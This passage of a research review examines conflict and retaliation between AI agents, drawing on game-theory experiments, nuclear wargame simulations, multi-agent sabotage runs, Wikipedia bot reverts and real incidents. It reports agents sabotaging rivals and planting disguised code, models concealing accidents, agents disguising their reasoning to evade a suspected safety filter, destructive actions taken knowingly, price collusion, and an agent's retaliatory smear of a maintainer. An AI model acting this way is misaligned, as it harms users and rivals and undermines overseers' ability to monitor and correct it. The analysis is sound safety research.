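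The exact rates in the other experiments therefore deserve little trust. Claude 3 Haiku forgave 62.6% of the time and Gemma returned to cooperation 22% of the time, but these figures may reflect the prompt as much as the model. Comparisons within one experiment are safer, since the games with and without messages used nearly the same wording. But Tirapongprasert and colleagues report results for only one model and one basic prompt, so the benefit of messages could be larger, smaller or absent with other models or prompts. GPT-4's refusal to forgive has better support because Akata and colleagues repeated their test with many variations.

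### From matrix games to agents with tools

Games with two labelled options can isolate one influence at a time. They can show whether a warning about errors makes a model more forgiving, whether a sentence from the principal makes it hostile, and whether copies of the model return to cooperation after an accidental defection. A firm could run such tests on its own agent, with the prompt it intends to use, before connecting the agent to a rival's.

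Repeated games leave out most of what an agent with tools would have to do. Birch's agent would first have to notice that orders were failing, then search its logs and decide whether Alder was responsible. In the games, the prompt includes a correct account of what the other side did. A model that chooses "defect" in a game might only block Alder's queries or alert a member of staff if it had those options. A model that always cooperates in games might still disable Alder's server because the server was in the way of its task, without treating this as a move against another player.

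These games also rarely last more than a few dozen moves. An agent working for weeks would have to decide which records to keep, and might keep a record of the outage but lose the evidence that it was an accident.

The studies also tested a narrow range of models. The experiment with both errors and messages used only Gemma-3-12B, the retaliation figures come only from Qwen 2.5, and the staged betrayal used only Gemini Pro. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested the more recent GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six repeated games, but none was the prisoner's dilemma. The models differed widely there too. In a game where the least cooperative player limits what everyone earns, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 got 5 points each time and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 0.62. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, or paired different companies' models in a game with both errors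 and messages.

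## AI agents with conflicting tasks and in simulated crises

In the repeated games, a model learns from the prompt that it has an opponent and what the opponent just did, but an agent working on a shared computer has to find this out for itself. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what happened when agents with real software tools and incompatible instructions encountered each other.

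### Three agents and one backend

In each run, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines (simulated computers). A fourth machine held the backend, or server side, of an application, written in Python. Anthropic told one agent to rewrite the backend in Rust, another in Go and another in TypeScript. None of them knew at the start that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model. Anthropic got the idea from behaviour it had seen in real deployments, and the system card for its model Mythos 5 describes a similar contest that arose by accident.

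The agents soon noticed one another's interference, and all the models quickly assumed it was deliberate. They blamed the right parties but were wrong about the motive, since each agent was only carrying out an instruction. Birch's agent made a similar mistake when it took Alder's runaway query for an attack.

The agents then protected their own work and sabotaged the others'. They disabled rivals' accounts, repeatedly shut down rivals' programs and planted malicious code that seemed to belong to another agent. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its backend as a rival's version so that the rival's monitoring would leave it alone. Because three agents were in conflict, such disguises could also lead an agent to retaliate against the wrong rival.

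*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that Anthropic deliberately assigned the conflicting tasks and gave the agents administrator rights, which made the lockouts possible. The runs therefore show how such a conflict develops but not how often one would arise in ordinary use.

### How the conflicts ended

A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Some runs were still unsettled after four hours.

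With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 usually reached some resolution within two hours, but dozens of the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended without one.

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed its actions and joined the others in a truce. A lockout stops the exchange of attacks, which may have given the winner time to work out what the others had been trying to do, but it still does harm. If Alder's agent shut Birch's out for half an hour before relenting, Birch would lose half an hour of orders, and its staff might retaliate before they heard of any truce.

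Greater capability can speed up both force and diplomacy, because a more capable agent can be quicker to lock its rivals out and quicker to realise that they are following orders. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating. It attributes the worst spirals, those of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to the agents repeatedly failing to consider each other's goals. Recognising the harm did not always deter an agent either. One Mythos Preview agent described revoking the others' access as "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but then weighed this against an endless contest that would make the service unusable.

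Training may matter more than capability. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record in a simulated vending-machine business while breaking truces and fabricating supplier bids. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation writes that earlier Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a competitive version of the test. Anthropic traced this to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out of Opus 4.8. A firm that trains its agent to resist hostile agents could therefore make it worse at avoiding conflict.

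It is also unclear from the vending results how long a truce would last. The shared-backend runs ended after four hours, so the agents had little time to be tempted to break their agreements.

### How the agents made peace

The agents got out of the conflict by recognising that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. Anthropic had not set up a channel between them, so they left messages in text files and in the notes that accompany code changes. In many of the runs that ended well, they apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly" by running a disguised program in the background.

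Apologizing took a language model almost no effort. Removing the malicious code was riskier, because the agent gave up a weapon that the others might still have had. That risk made the apology easier to believe. The removal was also a limited form of restitution, since it repaired some of the damage, but it did not make up for the hours of work that the sabotage had destroyed. Because the agents usually apologized and removed the code together, the experiment can't show which step mattered most, or whether an apology alone would have worked.

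Agents that act for rivals might find it hard to copy the appeal to a human. Three agents working on one codebase can reasonably expect that somebody is in charge of it. Alder's and Birch's agents have no common boss, and an agent that asked its own firm would hear only that firm's side of the quarrel.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter without a human by agreeing to compare the performance of the three versions and keep the best one. In one run, the agent working in Rust proposed this after reasoning privately that Rust would probably win. It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled", and elsewhere in its reasoning it reminded itself not to be seen choosing measurements that favored it. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and handed over the codebase.

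Agreeing on a test before knowing the result is a sensible way to end a dispute, similar to the Icelandic promise to accept the arbitrators' verdict. But in Iceland both sides usually chose the arbitrators, while here the agent that expected to win proposed the criteria. It would be fairer to let each agent name one criterion, or to take the criteria from someone with no stake in the result.

### What the truces cost the users

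The losing agents gave up something that belonged to their users. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* describes the contest as a successful truce but a failed delegation, because two of the three users did not get what they had asked for. By that measure, the contest did no better than a lockout, which also leaves one language in place. Its advantages were stopping the sabotage and selecting a version that did well on the agreed test.

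That test could easily have left out what the users cared about. A user might want TypeScript because the staff who will maintain the program already know it, and a few milliseconds of extra speed would not make up for losing that advantage. An agent that concedes a contest also gives up its user's claim, perhaps without asking, whereas a family that accepted cattle to settle a feud was giving up its own.

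The agents could avoid this by separating the ceasefire from the settlement. They could stop the sabotage and restore one another's access immediately, then leave the choice of language to their users. Truces under the Albanian Kanun worked this way. This delays the settlement, but the delay does much less damage if the agents aren't attacking one another in the meantime.

Users can also lose out even when their agents are not fighting. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where several users' agents shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

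The remedies depended on the setting. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when agents shared a budget. For group orders, stopping agents from placing an order until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running the task again. A similar rule could require an agent to read any message from a rival before retaliating against that rival. Rival firms can rarely share a single agent.

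Agents that readily settle conflicts with each other may also make agreements that harm outsiders. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product at the same cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they still used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Training agents to settle every conflict of interest among themselves could therefore end the sabotage between Alder and Birch but raise prices for their customers.

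### Language models in charge of rival states

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight imaginary nations over 14 turns, with copies of one language model controlling all eight. They tested five models this way, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. On each turn, an agent could send public or private messages and choose up to three other actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. They told the agents in the prompt that these actions would have real-world consequences.

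All five models escalated to some degree, and most did so even in a scenario that began without conflict. The nations tended to fall into arms races, and in rare cases one of them used nuclear weapons. Escalation was often sudden and hard to predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study with similar results for 12 later models. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

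In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied longer crises between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, totalling 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

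In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side chose limited nuclear use or an option higher on the escalation scale, though two of the higher options are only threats. In 16 games, at least one side reached the level of threatening the other's cities. In the one remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once.

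Threats seldom made the other side back down. After an explicit threat ("if you do this, we will do that"), the opponent reduced its level of force on the next turn 27% of the time. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model ever chose one, and models de-escalated only by using less force.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Nine games had no deadline, and in twelve the players knew the game would end after 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight deadline games. It reached the level of nuclear use in one of its five open-ended games, including the one against itself, and in every deadline game. Game theory offers a partial explanation, since retaliation deters only if there is a next turn. The deadline scenarios also tended to be more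 alarming, and one included a warning that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a contest over mineral rights, where its survival was not at stake and the deadline decided who took everything.

### Accidents that nobody admitted

Payne's games included execution errors. Whenever a side chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps more extreme. Only the affected side learned that this was an accident, and the prompt encouraged it to consider telling its opponent in its next public statement.

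Accidents occurred on 46 turns in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Some saw an advantage in staying silent. Gemini reasoned that its accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and planned to exploit that impression. Opponents treated accidents as deliberate. In two games, an accident turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

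Payne compares the opponents' reading to the common human bias of explaining what others do by their character rather than their circumstances. Suspicion of some opponents was reasonable, however. When Claude took strong action, it went beyond its announced intention 60% to 70% of the time, so accidents probably explain only a minority of these cases. GPT-5.2 exceeded its announcements on only about 10% of its turns, so an unexpected jump on its part was more likely to be an accident. An agent that usually does what it says is more likely to be believed when it apologises for a mistake.

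The program also encouraged suspicion by showing players a record of cases where an opponent had gone far beyond its stated intention, under a heading that called them past deceptions. An accident that created a large enough gap would have been included. Labeling the same events "unexplained" might have led to different responses.

The effect of the accidents on escalation is also hard to estimate. Accidents could happen only once a side had reached the nuclear part of the scale, so more aggressive games had more of them. Only three games had none, too few for a comparison. To measure the effect, researchers would have to run the same scenarios with and without accidents, and force a model to disclose its accidents in some of the games.

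### How well the crisis results hold up

The rules of Payne's game gave the models reasons to escalate. They could gain territory by force but not by making concessions, and the scenarios included warnings that backing down would cause allies to defect or the regime to fall. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same prompts, so the prompts cannot have dictated the outcome. This is a good argument that the models differ, but it doesn't show that any of them would use nuclear weapons as readily under other rules.

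The best check so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and the company Scale AI. The researchers asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. They recommended actual use much less often, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate at 1.9%.

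These rates look far lower than Payne's partly because they are measured per answer rather than per game. An average game in his tournament involved about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, 45% of games would include nuclear use. The rules of the game and an opponent that escalates in return could explain some of the remaining gap.

The answers were also unstable. All five attempts at the same question agreed in only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three chose them more often when the prompt included added sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and mentioning a nuclear strike. Payne's 21 games, most of them unique combinations of players and scenario, are too few to separate a model's stable tendencies from this kind of variation.

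*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that even the language a model reasons in can change its decision. Nine models each made the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, whether it was winning or losing. This is consistent with its behaviour near a deadline in Payne's games and shows that its restraint in the open-ended games does little to predict how it will act in other situations.

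None of these studies directly replicates Payne's tournament, which has no human baseline because all its players were models. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and others, which found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US-China wargame that had no nuclear options.

### Why the backend agents made peace

Mythos 5 agents nearly always ended their conflict by agreement, while the models in Payne's crises never made a concession. The two experiments differed in several ways:

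| | Anthropic's shared backend | Payne's nuclear crises |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponent** | Unknown at first, then taken for a saboteur | A rival leader whom the briefing described as dangerous |
| **Communication** | Notes and files, whenever an agent chose to write them | A public statement each turn |
| **Human to ask** | Yes | No |
| **Result of giving way** | The user's task went undone | The agent lost territory and could lose the game |

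The agents could send messages in both experiments, so communication alone does not explain the contrast. The backend agents could learn from a message that the hostility was a mistake, but the conflict of interest in the nuclear crises was real, and an honest message could not remove it. The backend agents could also take their dispute to a higher authority, while a model playing a head of state had none.

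The models themselves may matter as much as the setting. Payne used Claude Sonnet 4, which is older than all the models in Anthropic's experiment, and the older models in that experiment were also bad at making peace. Running Mythos 5 in the nuclear game would help to separate the effects of model and setting, as would telling the backend agents that they worked for competing firms and that no human was available.

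Alder and Birch's situation falls between those in the two experiments. They compete for customers, but both do better if the wholesale exchange keeps working, and their agents can talk to each other. However, there is no person whose authority to decide both agents would accept.

### Copies, invented stakes and suspected tests

The three backend agents were always copies of one model. Copies may find it easier to guess what the others want, but they also tend to make the same mistake at the same time. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on another project, 18 gave their code branches the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, its agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

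Such uniform behaviour can cause harm even when no agent is hostile. In another experiment, agents had to share a system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, checking up to 30 times a second for a chance to run their jobs. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. An agent that saw only its own failed requests could easily have concluded that it was under attack.

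Payne's games between copies suggest that a model's usual tendency can also grow stronger when it plays a copy of itself. Claude's game against itself reached a threat to destroy cities and ended in seven turns, while GPT-5.2's lasted the full 40. With only one such game per model, the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the finding that prompt format often has larger effects when a model plays a copy.

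Every experiment used invented stakes, which may affect how models behave. When Touchent asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer, so the final version presented the decision as a move in a board game. The launch rates may reflect how models play games more than what they would advise in a real crisis.

The truces could have the opposite problem, since a model that suspects a test may make peace because it expects someone to be watching. The Mythos Preview agent that worried about "real colleagues" apparently thought that the others might be real, but one line of reasoning is weak evidence about the other runs. Anthropic could check by comparing truce rates between runs in which an agent mentions a test in its reasoning and runs in which none does.

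## Conflicts between automated systems in real use

Staged conflicts can show that agents are capable of a retaliation spiral, but not how often spirals happen in real use. The best measurements come from Wikipedia, where volunteers run bots that repair links, remove vandalism and do other routine editing. These bots follow fixed rules and are much simpler than AI agents, but they have different owners and work on the same pages, and the site keeps a public record of every edit.

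### Bots that undo each other's edits

In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues measured conflict on Wikipedia by counting reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of an article. They computed a short code from the full text of every version, so versions with the same code were identical. When an old code reappeared, they recorded a revert against whoever had made the edit just after the restored version. Their data covered 13 language editions over roughly Wikipedia's first ten years.

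In that time, the average bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human reverted other people three times. Bots also traded reverts more evenly than people did, typically about a month apart, and some exchanges lasted years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to collaborate can end up in continuous disagreement. They also pointed out that bots edit far more than people do and that a smaller share of their edits are reverts, so the higher count doesn't mean bots fight more.

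*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) examined what the bots were doing when they reverted each other. It covered 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven language editions, up to the end of 2016. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other one on the same article. Half of the reverts undid an edit that was more than 62 days old. Tsvetkova and colleagues had added up each pair's reverts across all articles, so two bots that undid each other's work on different pages could look as if they were retaliating.

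One supposed fight between bots concerned the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in its title, and Xqbot updated an old link to match. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the link again, which returned the page to its earlier state. This counts as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot, but both bots were running the same code, and the disagreement was between the two editors over how to punctuate the title.

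To classify the rest, Geiger and Halfaker read samples of edits, the bots' applications for approval and related discussions. They then wrote more than 60 search patterns for the short summaries that bots leave with their edits, and checked random samples of the matches. Repairs to redirects and links between language editions accounted for 95.8% of the reverts. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that genuine conflict accounted for at most 4%, and most likely about 0.5%. Only 0.5% to 1% of bots' edits to articles reverted other bots, so the lower estimate means 25 to 50 conflict reverts per million bot edits to articles.

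The genuine fights had ordinary causes:

| Bots | Cause | Extent | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II | A bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references, which AnomieBOT restored | 396 reverts on 15 pages, including 41 on one page in four days | CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed the bug |
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Mathbot wrote links in a long form that FrescoBot shortened | 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012 | A developer changed the code after a complaint |
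| RussBot and Cydebot | An administrator updated the instructions for one bot but not the other | A short exchange | RussBot's developer removed the outdated instruction |
| Mathbot and several link-fixing bots | The owners disagreed about which links the mathematics lists should contain | Recurred when Mathbot updated its lists | Two months of debate led to separate lists |

Each of these bots was doing its own task, not retaliating, and would have made the same edits no matter who had undone its work. The result still resembled the echo between two tit-for-tat players, because each revert undid one edit and the exchange continued at the same level until a person stepped in.

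People had already found and settled the problem in every bot fight that Geiger and Halfaker examined. Wikipedia's rules make this fairly easy. A bot needs approval for a specific task before it can edit articles, its owner must respond to complaints, and any administrator can block it. The owners also share a goal. Taha Yasseri, one of Tsvetkova's co-authors, says in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* that the bots were not competing and all worked to improve the encyclopedia. Rival retailers have no common goal and no administrators, so their agents could easily clash more often.

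The 0.5% estimate may also be too low. Identified fights made up 1.39% of the reverts on the English edition but at most 0.03% on any other. Bots on the English edition may have fought more, but Geiger and Halfaker had worked mainly on that edition and may have missed fights elsewhere. They also counted only exact restorations of an earlier version, so they would have missed a bot that undid only part of another's edit. Even so, their reading of individual cases is much stronger evidence about conflict than a count of reverts. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought that the conflicts they observed had probably ended after 2013, when a central database took over the links between languages.

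If Alder's agent keeps cancelling changes that Birch's agent makes to a shared stock list, the number of cancellations in their logs is weak evidence of hostility. Better evidence would be whether Birch's agent restored the same changes, how quickly it did so, and what task each agent had. An agent's own explanation is useful but can be wrong. For example, CyberBot II continued to label its edits as rescuing sources while a bug made it delete them.

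### How two pricing rules reached $23 million

In the spring of 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs drove up the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, until one copy cost more than $23 million. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the programs' rules by checking the page repeatedly. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

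A full round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they rose almost 27% a day and doubled about every three days. At that rate, a price of $135 would pass $23 million in 51 days. Retaliation grows in the same way when the product of the two sides' response ratios is above 1. To stop the price rise, profnath would have had to undercut its rival by at least 21%, instead of 0.17%.

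Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath apparently wanted to slightly undercut its competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if someone ordered one, so it needed a higher price to make a profit. Neither seller was trying to hurt the other, and the loop probably did little damage, because used copies were available from $35.54.

On 19 April, the day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. Somebody had evidently noticed and reset the price, but the climb would have started again unless one of the sellers also changed its program. A maximum price in either program would have stopped it permanently. Retaliating agents could have a similar limit on the total harm they may do, which would hold even if they misjudged the ratio between one retaliation and the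 next.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

A forced halt seems to have broken a much faster loop during the "flash crash", when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Part of the danger came from stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next order.

Duffy (2010), in testimony to the US Senate for the exchange operator CME, described a sudden price drop in the E-Mini, a heavily traded contract on the S&P 500 share index. At 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second. The gap between the best offers to buy and sell, normally 0.25 points, briefly widened to 6.5. CME's system then paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could submit new orders.

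After the pause, selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared and the price began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. One fund manager's program had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery began while a major source of the selling was still active. This fits the idea that the pause interrupted the feedback between falling prices and automatic sales.

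The evidence comes from a single afternoon, and the price might have recovered without the pause. The recovery was also incomplete. The futures industry group FIA reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders waiting near those prices stayed much lower than before. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee judged that the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news.

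A short pause is less likely to stop retaliation than to stop a market crash. In the crash, the selling programs were reacting to a price, not to an injury by a particular rival, and the pause gave other buyers time to step in. An outsider can't end a quarrel between Alder and Birch by placing an order. If each agent still believes that the other attacked it, both may resume retaliating when the pause ends. CME could also halt every trade in the contract on its own system, whereas a pause rule for AI agents would have to cover attacks sent over the open internet.

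### Agents that shut one another down

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes an unplanned conflict among AI agents. The software that ran the agents was slightly faulty, and many independent copies of the model ended up sharing the same computing resources. The copies terminated one another's programs and tried to protect their own. Some gave their programs misleading names, launched decoys or wrote background scripts that shut down duplicates.

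When other agents stopped their programs, some agents wrongly blamed a safety filter. They thought it was scanning their reasoning for certain words, so they began to disguise their vocabulary to get past it. This could also have made their reasoning harder for overseers to read, just when somebody needed to understand the conflict.

A fault in shared software was enough to cause this conflict, whereas the agents in Anthropic's later contest over one codebase were given incompatible instructions. But the agents in this case all worked for the same company, which could end the conflict by repairing the software. Not every shutdown is retaliation, either, because an agent may terminate a duplicate only to free up memory.

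More general tests in the system card suggest that an agent may do harm even when it recognises that its actions are wrong. Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 did. In some of these cases, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it recognised the actions as transgressive while taking them.

### An agent's attack on a maintainer

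In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down, the agent tried to damage his reputation by publishing a blog post that attacked him personally.

Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project required human involvement in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to the agent's blog rather than to his account. Although nobody else was retaliating, the harm spread further when the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Ars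 Technica then withdrew the article.

Before the agent's operator came forward, Shambaugh considered two explanations. Someone could have told the agent to write the attack, or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Alternatively, the behaviour could have developed from the file that defined the agent's personality, which the agent could edit. The standard version of that file encouraged agents to have opinions and be resourceful before asking for help.

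The operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously. According to a copy of Shambaugh's account on Longterm Wiki, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. None of this establishes whether a person ordered the post. An operator's denial would be weak evidence, because admitting to ordering it could bring blame or a lawsuit.

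The blogger Matt reports in *Misaligned PRs* that the agent later apologised. But while its operator remained unknown, Shambaugh could not seek compensation from anyone or have the agent switched off. He responded by writing about the case publicly, so it did not become a spiral. If he had used his own agent and allowed it to respond in kind, the two agents could have exchanged accusations faster than readers could check them.

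### Agents with different owners

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examined a situation closer to that of rival principals. Agents with different owners each had an email account, lasting memory and control of a computer, and could communicate on shared chat servers. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The failures included impersonation, overloaded systems and agents passing defamatory claims to one another, any of which could start a conflict.

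One agent also showed a poor sense of proportion. A researcher who was not its owner asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it reset its whole email setup after the researcher approved this twice. It lost access to its mail and did not reliably delete the secret. An agent that responds to a rival this way could turn a small complaint into a serious loss.

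However, people initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to work independently, so a spiral had little chance to develop. Shapira and colleagues were also looking for weaknesses and did not try to measure how common they were.

The best-known agent incidents outside laboratories have mostly involved cooperation. Anderson discusses three. OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, Mythos 5 agents coordinated while pressuring a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and a hacking group divided an espionage campaign among Claude agents so that each part looked harmless. AI agents of rival principals did not retaliate against each other in any of these cases or in the matplotlib affair.

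### Which conflicts become public

Strange conflicts attract more attention than uneventful cases. Newspapers widely covered the idea that Wikipedia bots were at war, but people are much less interested in a bot that tidies up links. The same bias affects reports about AI agents. Anthropic described the faulty setup in which Mythos 5 agents shut one another down, but nobody has a reason to write about an agent that shares a computer without incident. Without a count of the uneventful cases, such a report shows that a conflict is possible but not how likely it is.

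Other conflicts never become public. Mathbot and FrescoBot undid each other's edits for more than two years before anyone noticed, even though anyone could inspect every edit on the site. Eisen learned of the Amazon loop only because a colleague wanted another copy of the book, and he thought it impossible that they had stumbled on the only such loop. Conflicts between companies are harder to see, because each company may mistake the other's retaliation for an ordinary outage. A company that discovers its agent has attacked a competitor also has good reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure could drive away customers and give the competitor evidence for a lawsuit.

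## Tests of apology, compensation and mediation between AI agents

Researchers have few chances to observe whether a payment or a third party can stop AI agents from retaliating in real use. In 2026, some tested both in games between language models.

### Apologies with an optional payment

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues tested Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended, for instance that one had defected while the other cooperated. The copies had not played that round themselves. Each copy decided whether to apologise and, if it did, wrote a message of up to 30 words. It also chose a reason from a list that included remorse and repairing trust. The copies then saw each other's answers and each chose one move, which ended the trial.

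The games used penalty points, so lower scores were better:

| | Conventional | Mild | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 2 each | 2 each | 5 each |
| **One defects** | 0 for the offender, 10 for the victim | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| **Both defect** | 6 each | 8 each | 8 each |

Apologising carried no penalty in 8,160 of the 8,640 two-agent trials. In the other 480, an agent that apologised could take over some of the other agent's penalty points. Most of the 8,160 trials also described an earlier round and who had apologised after it.

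Suppose Alder's agent defects against Birch's in the conventional game, which leaves Alder with 0 penalty points and Birch with 10. If Alder takes 5 of Birch's points, both have 5. Full restitution would require Alder to take 8, because Birch would have had 2 if both had cooperated. Defecting spared Alder only 2 points, so taking more than 2 leaves Alder worse off than if both had cooperated. In the harsh game, the offender's gain and the victim's loss are both 5, so a transfer of 5 points puts both agents exactly where cooperation would have.

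After a one-sided defection, every offender in the payment trials apologised, but not all of them paid. Each model had 30 such trials, and the last three columns cover only those in which the offender paid:

| Model | Offender paid | Average payment | Offender cooperated next | Victim cooperated next | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
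| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Gemini provides the best evidence that payment helps. Its offenders always cooperated on the next move, whether or not they had paid. The victims cooperated in all 8 trials with a payment but in only 4 of the 22 without one. Ufeoshi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not establish cause and effect, because the agents chose whether to pay. Still, all Gemini offenders in the same game received the same prompt, and their victims knew nothing else about them. The likely explanations are therefore the payment, the wording of the messages and the mix of games. Assigning payments at random would separate them.

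GPT-5.5 paid every time but once, so its results can't show what payment added. Both agents in Claude's pairs cooperated in 3 of 14 trials with a payment and 9 of 16 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Some Claude agents seem to have confused the two options, which the prompt called A and B. One paid 2 points and proposed that both "cooperate" by choosing Option A, which was defection, and both then chose it.

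Mistral's offenders always paid, but its victims almost always retaliated anyway. Across all the payment trials, exploited Mistral agents defected on the next move in 59 of 60 cases, compared with 39 for Gemini, 28 for Claude and 2 for GPT-5.5. A model's willingness to pay for its own offences is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond when a rival pays.

Free apologies were even less reliable. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting and rarely after being exploited, so their apologies at least showed who had defected. In all 30 trials without an earlier round, Mistral apologised after being exploited, and both sides then defected. A rival that took such an apology as a confession would blame the victim. After a one-sided defection, Claude apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but 23% of the time if only Claude had.

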